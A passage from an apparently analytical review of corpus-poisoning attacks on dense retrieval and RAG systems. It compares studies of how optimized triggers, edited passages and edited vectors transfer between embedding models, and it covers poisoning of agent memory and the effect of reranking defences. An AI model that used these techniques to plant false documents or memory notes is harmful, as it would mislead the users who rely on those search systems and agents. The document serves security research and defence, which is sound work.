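| The edited vector, copied unchanged | (3, 4) | 0 |
| A new embedding of C's text | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| The edited vector after the same quarter turn | (−4, 3) | 1 |

The attack fails with the copied vector because that vector is perpendicular to the query. Re-embedding C restores the cosine it had before the attack. Converting the vector preserves the attack, but the attacker has to know the right conversion, and real models aren't exact rotations of each other.

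An attacker often can't copy a vector from one model to another because their embeddings differ in size. MiniLM's have 384 coordinates and E5's have 768, for example, so there is no dot product between them. If the sizes match but the coordinates are unrelated, the copied vector points in an effectively random direction, and in 768 dimensions its cosine with a query would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. On E5, even irrelevant texts have a cosine of around 0.7 with the query, so the copied vector would probably rank last. It might do better between models trained from the same starting point, which may keep some coordinates in common.

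An operator who changes models has to embed the whole collection again, because the new query vectors aren't comparable with the old document vectors. Re-embedding erases every edit to a stored vector. The encoder computes each new vector from the text alone, which projection never changed, so the new vector doesn't depend on λ or the query. The attacker would have to rerun the attack on the new index to restore the edit.

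Likewise, a shared dataset with poisoned embeddings harms only people who keep the supplied vectors and embed their queries with the matching model.

The published cross-model tests discussed below all use planted text, which survives re-embedding. None of them tests the projection operation.

### Text aimed at many unknown queries

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (January 2025) tested transfer between seven encoders. It used the token-swapping attack from Zhong and colleagues, which targets a broad range of queries with a small set of passages. The researchers used training queries from Natural Questions to prepare 50 passages of 50 tokens each, then added them to the dataset's 2.7 million genuine passages. They tested the attack on 3,452 other queries and counted it as successful on a query if any planted passage ranked in the top 20.

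They used both the original code and a faster version, which targets the mean embedding of a batch of queries and cuts the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes. These results are for the faster version.

| Encoder used to prepare the passages | Success on the same encoder | Best success on any other encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 0.5% (Contriever-MS) |
| Contriever-MS | 95.4% | 8.9% (Contriever) |
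| ANCE | 43.4% | 0.1% (Contriever) |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 31.5% | 0.4% (DPR, trained on Natural Questions) |
| TAS-B | 23.9% | 0.2% (Contriever) |
| Dragon+ | 19.2% | 0.2% (Contriever) |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 12.0% | 0.3% (DPR, trained on several datasets) |

The full results, which also cover the original code and sets of ten passages, include 168 cross-model results. Only four are above 0.5%, all for passages prepared on Contriever-MS and tested on Contriever. Contriever-MS is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO, so some transfer isn't surprising, but the rate was at most 8.9%, and only 0.5% in the other direction. The two versions of DPR are also closely related, yet passages prepared for one almost never worked on the other. The researchers reached the same conclusion on MS MARCO.

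In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, the same group (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to newer models. They compared eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They planted 50 documents prepared on each model and tested them on the other seven, using Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. The documents reached the top 20 for less than 1% of queries in each of the 168 combinations of source model, target model and collection.

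We can learn little about transfer from some of those failures, because the documents rarely or never worked even on the model they were written for. Documents written for GTE, one of the language-model retrievers, never reached its top 20. Those written for Qwen3, Linq and ReasonIR succeeded on less than 1% of queries in at least one collection. Altogether, 49 of the 168 tests used documents with a success rate below 1% on the model they were written for.

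Contriever gives much better evidence. Documents prepared on it succeeded on 89% to 99.5% of queries when Contriever was also the target, but on less than 1% for every other target model. Documents prepared on either Qwen3 or ReasonEmbed also succeeded on less than 1% of queries against the other, even though ReasonEmbed builds on Qwen3.

These results cover an attacker who uses an existing model as the surrogate. Li and colleagues point out that a more determined attacker could first train a surrogate to imitate the target. They did not test this because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is, and good imitations of several large models would be expensive to train.

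### Text aimed at one known query

Transfer was much more common when the attacker knew the exact query. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one document per query. Each contained ten optimised tokens, which they call a trigger, followed by an instruction telling a chatbot to answer "Yes". To find a trigger, they sample thousands of candidates, make the tokens in the best ones more likely to be sampled, and repeat. The search needs only an embedding API and costs about $0.21 per query on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

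Triggers were prepared on each of eight models and tested on all eight with FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial passages. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the planted document reached the top five. Each row is the model used to prepare the trigger, and each column is the target model. The averages exclude results where the trigger was tested on the same model used to prepare it.

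| Prepared on | GTE | Contriever-MS | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Voyage | OpenAI | Qwen-v4 | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 100 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 64 |
| Contriever-MS | 40 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 56 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 40 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40 | 30 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 59 |
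| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Voyage | 60 | 40 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 60 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 71 |
| Qwen-v4 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 61 |
| Average from other models | 46 | 34 | 91 | 87 | 81 | 50 | 20 | 81 | 61 |

Chang and colleagues highlight the triggers prepared on OpenAI's model, which averaged 74% across eight target models, including 90% on OpenAI's own. On the other seven, the triggers averaged 71%, with a low of 20% on Contriever-MS.

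The choice of target mattered far more than the choice of surrogate. Averages ranged from 56% to 71% by surrogate and from 20% to 91% by target. OpenAI's model was the best surrogate and the hardest target, so transfer can work well in one direction and badly in the other.

Chang and colleagues also report that triggers transfer well within the Qwen family, with an average success rate of 91%. Triggers from the four models outside the family reached the same Qwen targets 81% of the time, so being related added only about ten percentage points. Most of the success came from the Qwen models being easy to attack. Triggers prepared on Qwen models averaged just 36% on models outside the family.

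Individual entries in the matrix are rough estimates. All 64 are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each comes from only ten queries. A trigger with a true success rate of 25% would fail on all ten about 6% of the time, so the zero for Contriever-MS against OpenAI doesn't show that transfer is impossible. Chang and colleagues' text also gives 10% for Qwen3 0.6B against OpenAI, while their matrix gives 30% for that pair and 10% for Qwen3 8B against OpenAI.

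The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts with the top-ranked genuine passage for each query. The attacker trims it to about 100 tokens and edits it using Contriever's gradients, with a limit on perplexity to keep the wording natural. A language model then adds a sentence with a false answer. The edits are meant to keep the passage highly ranked once it contains that sentence.

Qian tested one such document per query on a 361,000-passage subset of Natural Questions. The documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries on Contriever, and for an average of 64.7% on five systems that played no part in preparing them:

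| Target | Queries with the planted document in the top ten |
|---|---|
| DPR | 72.8% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% |

Unlike the other models, ColBERTv2 stores a vector for each token instead of one for the whole document. For the commercial models, Qian kept the documents fixed and built a new index from the text, as a real operator's system would.

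Architectural similarity to Contriever can't be the main reason for the high DPR figure, although that is Qian's explanation. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, passages prepared on Contriever had a success rate of 0.0% on both versions of DPR, even though the models have similar architectures in that study too. Qian's documents were edited copies of relevant passages aimed at known queries, while the HotFlip passages were strings of optimised tokens aimed at unknown queries.

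The attacker in *Confundo* (February 2026) trains a small language model to write texts of up to 40 tokens, so there is no need to search for each text separately. During training, the model gets a higher reward for texts that are similar to the question according to three surrogate embedding models: BGE-small, MiniLM and Contriever. The reward also depends on how many words the text shares with the question, measured with part of the BM25 formula, and on whether a test chatbot gives the attacker's answer.

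All three surrogates retrieved the finished texts almost every time. So did E5-base-v2, BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine, none of which had a role in training. The systems normally passed the top three results to the chatbot.

*Confundo* also compares training on one surrogate with training on all three, measuring how often the chatbot gave the attacker's answer. Training on one surrogate raised success mainly when the target system used that same model, while training on all three raised it for all three models and for the three unseen systems. This is evidence that using varied surrogates helps, but it doesn't show whether the documents were retrieved more often or were more persuasive once retrieved.

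E5 is the cleanest test of transfer among the unseen targets. BM25 is a less clean test because the training explicitly rewarded the word overlap that BM25 measures. But success on BM25 also rose when the attacker used three embedding models instead of one. Since BM25 uses no embeddings, the extra models can't have helped there by exploiting anything specific to embeddings. They probably pushed the writer towards wording that any search system would rank highly.

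### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The five studies gave their attackers different information and counted success differently.

| Study | Surrogate | Target | What the attacker knows | Planted text | Measure | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* | Each of seven encoders | The other six | The surrogate's weights and sample queries | 10 or 50 passages of optimised tokens | Top 20, 2.7 million passages | 0–8.9%, nearly all 0% |
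| Li and colleagues | Each of eight retrievers | The other seven | The surrogate's weights and sample queries | 50 documents of optimised tokens | Top 20, three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | Below 1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Each of eight models | The other seven | The exact query and the surrogate's embeddings | An instruction after ten optimised tokens | Top five, 58,000 passages | 0–100%, average 61% |
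| Qian | Contriever | Five other systems | The exact query, its top-ranked passage and the surrogate's weights | An edited genuine passage with a false claim | Top ten, 361,000 passages | 57–73%, average 65% |
| *Confundo* | BGE-small, MiniLM and Contriever together | E5-base-v2, BM25 and a hybrid engine | The question, but nothing about the target system | A short text that states a false answer | Top three in the default set-up | Close to 100% |

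Differences in the cutoff k can't explain why some studies found near-zero transfer and others found more. The two studies with the lowest transfer rates used the most lenient cutoff, the top 20, so a common cutoff would probably widen the gap.

As with GASLITE, knowing the query makes a very large difference even when the model stays the same. Li and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 using 50 documents and full access to its weights, and reached the top 20 for at most 11% of unseen queries. Chang and colleagues, who knew each query, reached the top five on the same model every time without access to its weights. The two studies used different collections, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

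An attack's success also depends on how the query is worded. *Confundo* found that, in tests on a known retriever, rewording the questions cut the success of rival attacks by 40% to 50% but that of its own attack by only 7%. Chang and colleagues' matrix and Qian's five cross-model results both use the original queries, so an attacker who has to guess both the model and the wording would probably do worse than those figures suggest.

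The collection also affects how often an attack succeeds. On Contriever, Qian's success rate fell from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% with 21 million. Chang and colleagues found no relationship between success and collection size across 11 collections, but their attack worked better where genuine documents matched the queries less closely. It never failed on NFCorpus, a medical collection where the fifth-best genuine document had an average cosine of about 0.64 with the query. On MS MARCO, that average was about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed.

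The transfer matrix covers only FiQA, one of the easier collections to attack. When planted documents with ten-token triggers were tested on the same model they were crafted for, they reached the top five for 98% of FiQA queries, compared with 74% on MS MARCO. Transfer rates would probably also be lower on MS MARCO.

For these reasons, the difference between Chang and colleagues' 61% and Qian's 65% means little, and *Confundo*'s near-perfect result doesn't show that its method transfers best. The gap between near-zero success rates and rates above 50% is too large to dismiss, but the attacks that transferred had both the exact query and, in most cases, text with plenty of relevant wording, and no study varies the two separately.

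### Would ordinary relevant text have done as well?

A text on the right subject can rank highly without being optimised against a surrogate model, as Wu and Saxena's passages showed. To show that an optimisation transferred, a study therefore has to compare the optimised text with an unoptimised text on the same subject, using the target model. None of the five studies does this for its cross-model results.

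The omission matters least in the two studies of text aimed at unknown queries. Their transfer rates were close to zero, so there was almost no success that could have come from ordinary wording.

Chang and colleagues tested their instruction without a trigger, and it never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. The instruction is unrelated to the queries, so this is good evidence that the trigger was responsible for the high rankings. It doesn't show whether the trigger contained anything beyond relevant words. Most words in the one trigger they print in full are from the query or describe the same subject. On FiQA, the most common token in the triggers was "business".

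Another of their experiments suggests the choice of words often matters more than their order. They took triggers that worked on a model and scattered the tokens through the document at random. On six of the eight models, the document still reached the top five for 68% to 91% of queries. The rate was only 22% on Contriever-MS and 6% on OpenAI's model, which were also the two hardest targets for triggers made for other models. A useful control would replace the trigger with a few keywords from the query and test the document on every target model.

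In a separate test on Contriever, Chang and colleagues measured how highly false documents rank on relevance alone by planting passages that gave a wrong answer to a question, with no trigger or other optimisation. The passages reached the top five for 56% of Natural Questions queries, 46% of MS MARCO queries and 100% of HotpotQA queries. Putting the query at the start raised the first two figures to 99% and 97%. An attacker can write such a passage without using an embedding model, so a 60% success rate for relevant text on an unfamiliar model isn't, by itself, evidence of transfer.

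*Confundo* includes a similar comparison. Removing the retrieval reward from training reduced the share of questions for which the system retrieved the text from 100% to 66%. The text was still about the question, so relevance accounts for a large part of the success. But that test targeted BGE-small, one of the three surrogates. The figure could be higher or lower for E5, which the attacker hadn't used.

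Qian's control has the same limitation, because Qian ran it on Contriever but not on the five other systems. In the control, a language model added the false sentence to the original passage without the edits guided by Contriever, and the document reached the top ten for 38.2% of queries. The full attack reached 84.6%, so the edits added about 46 percentage points.

Without the unedited version's average score on the other models, we can't tell how much of the attack's benefit transferred. If that score was also 38.2%, the edits added about 26 points on those models, a little over half of what they added on Contriever. If it was 65%, none of the benefit transferred. Either is possible, because one added sentence can affect a passage's embedding differently on each model.

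Ben-Tov and Sharif used a suitable control when they reran their attack on E5 and OpenAI's model. For each model, they searched one index with the complete adversarial passages and another with the same hostile messages about Harry Potter but without the optimised text. Qian's documents would need only the same comparison, with the edited and unedited versions planted in separate indexes for each target model.

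## What decides whether a manipulation carries over?

A planted text is most likely to work on a second model if its wording is relevant to the query, because most embedding models rate such wording as highly similar to the query. Some target models are much easier to attack than others. Using a surrogate from the same family as the target can also help, but less reliably.

Because an edited vector has no wording that a second model could embed, the attacker needs a map, a formula that converts the first model's coordinates into the second's. Researchers have built fairly accurate maps, but nobody appears to have used one to change a ranking.

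### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where a planted text should transfer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning: the text contains words relevant to the query | To nearly every model, and to keyword search | Relevant text with no optimisation does far worse on an unfamiliar model than optimised text |
| Shared features: the two models have similar training data, architecture or tokenisers | Mainly to relatives of the surrogate | Relatives are no easier to reach than unrelated models |
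| Easy target: the target ranks many kinds of planted text highly | To the same few targets, whichever surrogate the attacker uses | A target's results vary widely from one surrogate to another |

More than one explanation can hold for the same attack. The theory behind the search method of Chang and colleagues helps to show how they fit together. It assumes that a text's similarity to the query is a sum of separate contributions from its tokens:

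score(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Real encoders only approximate this, but to the extent that it holds, a trigger transfers if its tokens also contribute heavily on the target model. Words from the query should contribute heavily on any good model, but an odd token that happens to score well on the surrogate may contribute nothing on the target.

In an experiment consistent with this, they attached a trigger optimised for one malicious message to other messages of various lengths. Similarity to the query rose every time, from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76, so the trigger accounted for most of the similarity.

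### Words meant to hide a document

The clearest evidence for shared meaning comes from an attack that backfired. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who try to push a relevant document out of the search results by adding ten tokens to it. Their method chooses the tokens on a surrogate model, Qwen1.5-4B, without access to the target model or to real queries. For comparison, they also gave a language model the real query and asked it to write words that would lower the document's rank. It wrote those words without using an embedding model.

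They tested both on seven retrievers, using questions on economics, psychology, biology and robotics from BRIGHT, a difficult search benchmark. The table gives the average share of relevant documents that reached the top 50.

| Retriever | Original documents | With optimised tokens | With the language model's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
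| SFR-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

The language model's words made the documents easier to find with all seven retrievers. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that language models tend to write related words even when told not to. The words' relevance can explain the result. Nobody had tuned them to any retriever, which rules out features shared with a surrogate as the cause. The gains were only two to five percentage points, perhaps because the documents were already relevant.

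### Related models

The optimised tokens did the most damage on Qwen1.5-7B, a larger relative of the surrogate, as shared features would predict. But they did the least on Qwen3-0.6B, a later generation of the same family. Li, Cao and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to resist injected text, though they have no direct evidence. The tests of promoted documents were also uneven, with a small advantage for related models in the Qwen family and almost none for the two versions of DPR.

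Vocabulary may be one of the features that matter. The attack in the table uses the surrogate's first layer, which assigns each token a vector before the model takes context into account. It compares every token in the document with every token in some sample queries. Li, Cao and colleagues also tested three of the retrievers with a version that uses the surrogate's finished embeddings. Switching from finished embeddings to the first layer increased the average damage from 0.8 to 6.7 percentage points on Qwen1.5-7B, but only from 1.5 to 2.6 on Jina and from 1.7 to 2.0 on EmbeddingGemma.

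Nearly all the extra damage was therefore to the model related to the surrogate. The two Qwen1.5 models very probably split text into the same tokens and assign those tokens similar vectors. However, they also share much of their training, and we can't separate these two possible causes with only one pair of related models.

Models also differ in their sensitivity to word order. Chang and colleagues optimised a trigger for the start of a document and then moved it elsewhere. On most models it still reached the top five for over half of the queries, but on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, success fell from 80% to almost zero when they moved the trigger 20 tokens along.

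This could explain why OpenAI's model was both the hardest target and the best surrogate in the transfer tests. A trigger made for it needs suitable words in a suitable order, while the words alone may be enough for models less sensitive to word order. Contriever-MS doesn't fit this explanation, though, because it was also sensitive to rearranged triggers, yet triggers made on it transferred worst.

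### Easy targets

In the same transfer tests, the choice of target affected success much more than the choice of surrogate, so some models must be easier to attack. Anisotropy is a possible reason. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) examined it in *MemPoison* with an attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and can store notes about past conversations. The attacker gets an agent to save a false note containing a short trigger that resembles a name. The agent's search is meant to retrieve this note when a later query contains the same trigger.

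Wang, Chen and Yang optimised triggers on one embedding model and tested them on others, using eight models in all. They also measured the similarity each model gives to 5,000 random pairs of texts. Models that gave random pairs higher similarities, such as E5 and ANCE, tended to rank the false note first more often. The triggers transferred less well to aMPNet, which gives random pairs low similarities. The researchers describe a positive trend but don't say how strong it is.

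This is only a correlation, and it adds limited support to Ben-Tov and Sharif's similar finding because seven of the eight models also appear in their study. Any other trait that the vulnerable models share could produce the pattern in both studies.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Wang, Chen and Yang suggest that crowded spaces are prone to hubs, which makes it easier to form a tight cluster of texts containing the trigger. But a hub ranks highly for many queries, and their optimisation is designed to keep the false note away from ordinary queries. The trigger appears in both the note and the query, so shared wording alone should raise their similarity on any model. Testing an unoptimised name on all eight targets would show how much of the transfer comes from shared wording.

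Wang, Chen and Yang's measurements help to explain why Arctic was so easy to cover with ideal vectors. They list Arctic among the models with high similarity between random texts, which fits the idea that it embeds its queries close together in a region of their own.

### A theorem about topics

Li, Cao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why an attack that hides a document should transfer. It assumes that retrievers group texts by topic. Let 𝒳 be the set of all texts on a topic, including both queries and documents. A retriever f is "precise" over the topic, with margin ε, if at least a share p of the texts X′ outside it satisfy

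sim(f(Xᵢ), f(Xⱼ)) ≥ sim(f(Xₖ), f(X′)) + ε

for every Xᵢ, Xⱼ and Xₖ in 𝒳. In other words, even the two least similar texts on the topic are more similar to each other than any text on the topic is to X′, by at least ε.

The test of how often this holds used ten documents on each of 24 topics, all written by a language model. These are some of the values of p, measured against the 230 documents on other topics.

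| Topic | Qwen1.5-7B, ε = 0 | Qwen1.5-7B, ε = 0.3 | Jina v3, ε = 0 | Jina v3, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 100% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Comedy films | 87% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| American politics | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chinese politics | 1% | 0% | 90% | 46% |

Most, but not all, topics formed clear groups, and Chinese politics formed one on Jina but not on Qwen. This is a problem for a theorem that uses the same topic for both surrogate and target. The test also included no queries, which many encoders place in a different region from documents.

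The theorem supposes that the attacker changes a document d into d′ using a surrogate g. The change has to make d′ less similar to every text on the topic than any two of those texts are to each other, by a positive margin ε_g. The proof then has two steps. First, d′ must lie outside the topic. Second, since the target f is precise over the topic, d′ has a low similarity to the user's query q on f as well, with probability p. The printed conclusion is

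sim(f(d′), f(q)) ≤ min sim(g(Xᵢ), g(Xⱼ)) − ε_f

The left side of the printed bound is a similarity on the target, but the right side uses similarities on the surrogate, and nothing in the assumptions connects the two scales. Suppose the lowest similarity within the topic is 0.3 on the surrogate and 0.8 on the target, and ε_f is 0.05. The definition allows an outside text to score up to 0.75 on the target, but the printed bound is 0.25.

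Replacing g with f on the right side gives a bound that follows from the definition. The appendix proof uses f, but it takes the maximum similarity within the topic instead of the minimum. The resulting bound is true but weak, because some texts on a topic are nearly identical, so the maximum is close to 1.

The probability in the corrected bound is still a problem because the share p describes all texts outside the topic, most of which are about something else entirely. An attacker's d′ is a document on the topic with ten tokens added, so it is far more likely than a random outside text to be one of the exceptions. A biology article with ten stray words at the end is still about biology. Even if the surrogate embeds it far from other biology texts, the target model need not.

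The researchers made an approximate check, treating each query and its relevant document as a complete topic. Among cases where the added tokens had not raised the document's similarity to the query on the surrogate, they did not raise it on the target either in 59% to 80%, depending on the subject. Similarity on the target fell by at least 0.05 in only 0.9% to 7.6% of these cases. The direction of the change therefore often carries over, but the change on the target is usually small. The check didn't include random tokens, which might also have lowered the similarity in most cases.

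### Why hiding is easier than promoting

An edit can lower a document's similarity to a query by moving its embedding in many different directions, but it can raise the similarity only by moving the embedding roughly toward the query. Suppose the document and query embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and an edit adds a vector that is perpendicular to both and half as long as the document embedding. The similarity falls to 0.7/√1.25, or about 0.63.

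In 768 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to both the document and the query. A random edit of this size would therefore almost always lower the cosine between them, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of raising it. Real text edits don't move embeddings in random directions, but this imbalance still matters for transfer. An edit that moves the document in unrelated directions in the surrogate and target models can still hide it in the target. To promote the document there, the edit has to move it in a similar direction in both models.

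Li, Cao and colleagues tried reversing their attack to promote a document instead of hiding it. They picked one economics document at random, treated it as the correct answer to every economics query, and optimised its added tokens to attract queries. The share of queries for which it reached the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They see this as a sign that promotion is possible with further work. The small gain also matches the near-zero transfer of other documents aimed at many unknown queries, so success at hiding documents is poor evidence about promoting them.

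### Carrying a vector across

For an edited vector, transfer depends on the map. The simplest case is a rotation, which here means any matrix R with RᵀR = I, including reflections. For any two vectors,

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v

so lengths, angles and cosines all stay the same. The projection formula contains only dot products and a multiple of q, so it rotates along with everything else:

Proj_Rq(Rh) = ((Rh · Rq) / (Rq · Rq)) Rq = R Proj_q(h)

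Therefore

R(h + λ Proj_q(h)) = Rh + λ Proj_Rq(Rh)

Editing a vector and then converting it to the second model's space gives the same result as converting it first and then making the edit there. If the two models differed only by a rotation, the attack would carry over with the same λ and produce the same ranking.

Real maps make errors, and errors in angle can add up. Suppose the edited vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the query on the first model, an angle of 18.2°. Suppose the converted vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the vector that a perfect map would have produced, an angle of 25.8°. In the worst case, the error points directly away from the query and the angles add to 44°, so the cosine with the query on the second model is

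0.95 × 0.9 − √(1 − 0.95²) × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.72

If the error is unrelated to the query's direction, the cosine is about 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86. Whether that is enough depends on how high the genuine documents score. The best passages in Ben-Tov and Sharif's two E5 searches scored 0.905 and 0.859. A vector at 0.72 would fall far below both, and one at 0.86 would be roughly level with the second.

### How accurate are real maps?

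A map between two models is fairly easy to learn from paired data, meaning the same texts embedded by both. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) embedded 10,000 documents with each of two models and computed the rotation that brought the two sets closest together. They then used one model for queries and the other for documents, for every combination of seven models. Search across different models failed almost completely without the rotation but became workable with it. A rotation usually did better than a linear map that could also stretch the space.

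They also prove that if the two models' dot products have a root-mean-square difference of δ, the best rotation leaves an average squared error of at most √(2D) δ, where D is the number of dimensions. For embeddings of length 1 in 768 dimensions, this guarantees an average cosine of 0.9 only if δ is about 0.005 or less. That requirement is very strict, but the errors they measured were far below the theoretical limit.

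Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, used 20,000 pairs to learn maps between MiniLM and aMPNet. A rotation recovered 95% to 97% of the top-ten results that a full upgrade to aMPNet would give, and a small neural network recovered 98% to 99%. For a much older kind of embedding, the best map recovered only 71.5%. These figures need some caution because Vejendla also reports 59% to 72% recovery with no map. That is surprisingly high for two models with different embedding sizes, and it conflicts with the near-total failure that Maystre and colleagues found.

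*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a map between two models can be learned even when an attacker has no pairs of embeddings of the same text. Its method, vec2vec, takes a large set of embeddings from each model, made from different texts, and trains neural networks to convert between them. The networks are trained so that converted embeddings are hard to distinguish from the second model's own, keep their distances from one another, and return to their original values when converted back.

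Across five text models, the converted vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct ones. The correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time. Results were much worse on text unlike the training data. When GTR vectors were converted to E5, accuracy fell from 84% on familiar text to 1% on medical records.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the neural networks with a single, nearly orthogonal matrix. It finds clusters in each set of embeddings, matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, and refines the result. With about 26,000 texts per model and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, it reached 96% to 100% accuracy on the same pairs of models. The original method takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

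### A high cosine can mislead

Average cosine is a weak measure of how well a map works when embeddings lie close together. For the map from GTR to E5, it was 0.82 on medical records and 0.83 on familiar text, even though accuracy had fallen sharply on the medical records. Jha and colleagues also tested optimal transport, an older matching technique, on the same pair of models. It reached an average cosine of 0.83 but never picked out the correct vector.

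Anisotropy explains why. On E5, a map that ignored its input and always returned the mean embedding would score about √0.7, or 0.84.

Dar subtracts the mean embedding before measuring, and gets cosines of only 0.49 to 0.71 for maps at least as accurate as that of Jha and colleagues. The two sets of figures are compatible. If the mean accounts for a fraction ρ of the embeddings' squared length, and the map reproduces it exactly, then a cosine of s without the mean becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)s with it. With ρ = 0.7, Dar's figures for maps into E5 become 0.85 to 0.89, close to the 0.83 to 0.87 that Jha and colleagues measured with their own map.

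High accuracy at picking out the correct vector can also wrongly suggest that an attacker could copy an edited vector unchanged from one model to another. E5, GTE and Stella, for example, all started from BERT, and Jha and colleagues found that their embeddings already match to some extent. Even with no map between the models, a vector from one was nearest to the correct vector from another at least 99% of the time.

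But that test compares one foreign vector with many native ones. In a search, the foreign vector is ranked against native document vectors by similarity to a native query, and the native vectors all share the model's common direction. The average cosine between GTE's and E5's vectors for the same text was 0.68, about the same as E5's cosine between a query and an unrelated statement. The query's GTE vector, placed in an E5 index, would therefore probably rank among the irrelevant documents. A map would raise its cosine to about 0.87, which could be enough to rank first in some searches.

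Optimised strings usually transfer poorly, even though the accuracy of these maps suggests that different models arrange texts in nearly the same way. The likely reason is that researchers build and test the maps on ordinary writing, which the models place similarly. An optimiser searches for unusual strings that score highly on one model, and a second model may place those strings differently. Relevant wording is ordinary writing, so the models place it similarly. A direct test would be to embed some optimised passages with two models and check whether a map still matches one set of embeddings to the other.

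### Who would need a map?

None of these studies used a map to change a ranking. Jha and colleagues used theirs to extract information from stolen embeddings and recovered some content from up to 80% of a sample of corporate emails. Dar also discusses the risk of leaks, while Maystre and colleagues and Vejendla wanted to make upgrading search systems cheaper.

An attacker who can write to the second index and run its encoder doesn't need a map, because they can embed the query with that encoder and make the edit there, with no conversion error. A map could help only someone who can write to an index but can't run its model, perhaps because the model is private. Even then, an attacker who can read the index could find a genuine document that answers the query and copy its vector. The copy would score the same as the original under any similarity measure.

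Operators are more likely than attackers to carry an edited vector over to a new embedding model, and could do so by accident. Re-embedding a collection from its text erases the edit, but maps between embedding spaces exist largely to avoid that expense. Vejendla's method keeps the old stored vectors and converts each new query to match them. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) proposes re-embedding only a small set of texts and updating the rest with a rotation. In both cases, a manipulated vector would stay in the index after the upgrade and keep roughly the same position relative to the attacker's chosen queries.

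## How much of the effect survives in a complete search system with defences?

How much of the effect survives depends on whether the attacker edited a stored vector or planted text. An edited vector helps the attacker only where the system compares vectors, so keyword search and reranking can cancel the gain, and re-embedding the document exposes the edit. Planted text has to get through every stage, and its success varies widely. Three older attacks lost most of their success in a fuller pipeline, but a fluent document aimed at one known query still reached the top ten about four fifths as often as before.

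### What each stage works on

Many search systems do more than compare embeddings. They cut long documents into chunks and embed each chunk separately. Hybrid search combines vector search with a keyword method such as BM25. A reranker then reorders the best candidates, using a neural network that takes the query and a candidate's text as one input. Reranking is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings, but too slow to run on a whole collection.

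| Stage | What it works on | Edited stored vector | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Text | No effect if the edit comes later | May separate the optimised words from the message |
| Vector search | Embeddings | Gets the full benefit of the edit | Ranks highly if its embedding is close to the query's |
| Keyword search | Text | No benefit | Ranks highly if it contains the query's words |
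| Reranking | Query and text together | No benefit | Ranks highly if it looks like an answer |

If the desert geology page had the cactus query's vector, it would come first in vector search, but a reranker would probably push it back down because the text has nothing to do with repotting. The biased documents that Wang and colleagues planted had relevant text, so a reranker might well have left them in place, but their experiment didn't include one.

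### Chunking and reranking

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three earlier attacks with and without these extra stages. PoisonedRAG puts the question into the planted document, Joint-GCG uses gradients from both the retriever and the language model, and The RAG Paradox is a black-box attack. They also built CRCP, an attack that optimises a document for both the retriever and the reranker across several chunk sizes. The table gives the share of questions the chatbot answered as the attacker wanted, as a range over three datasets and six language models.

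| Attack | Vector search only | With chunking and a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

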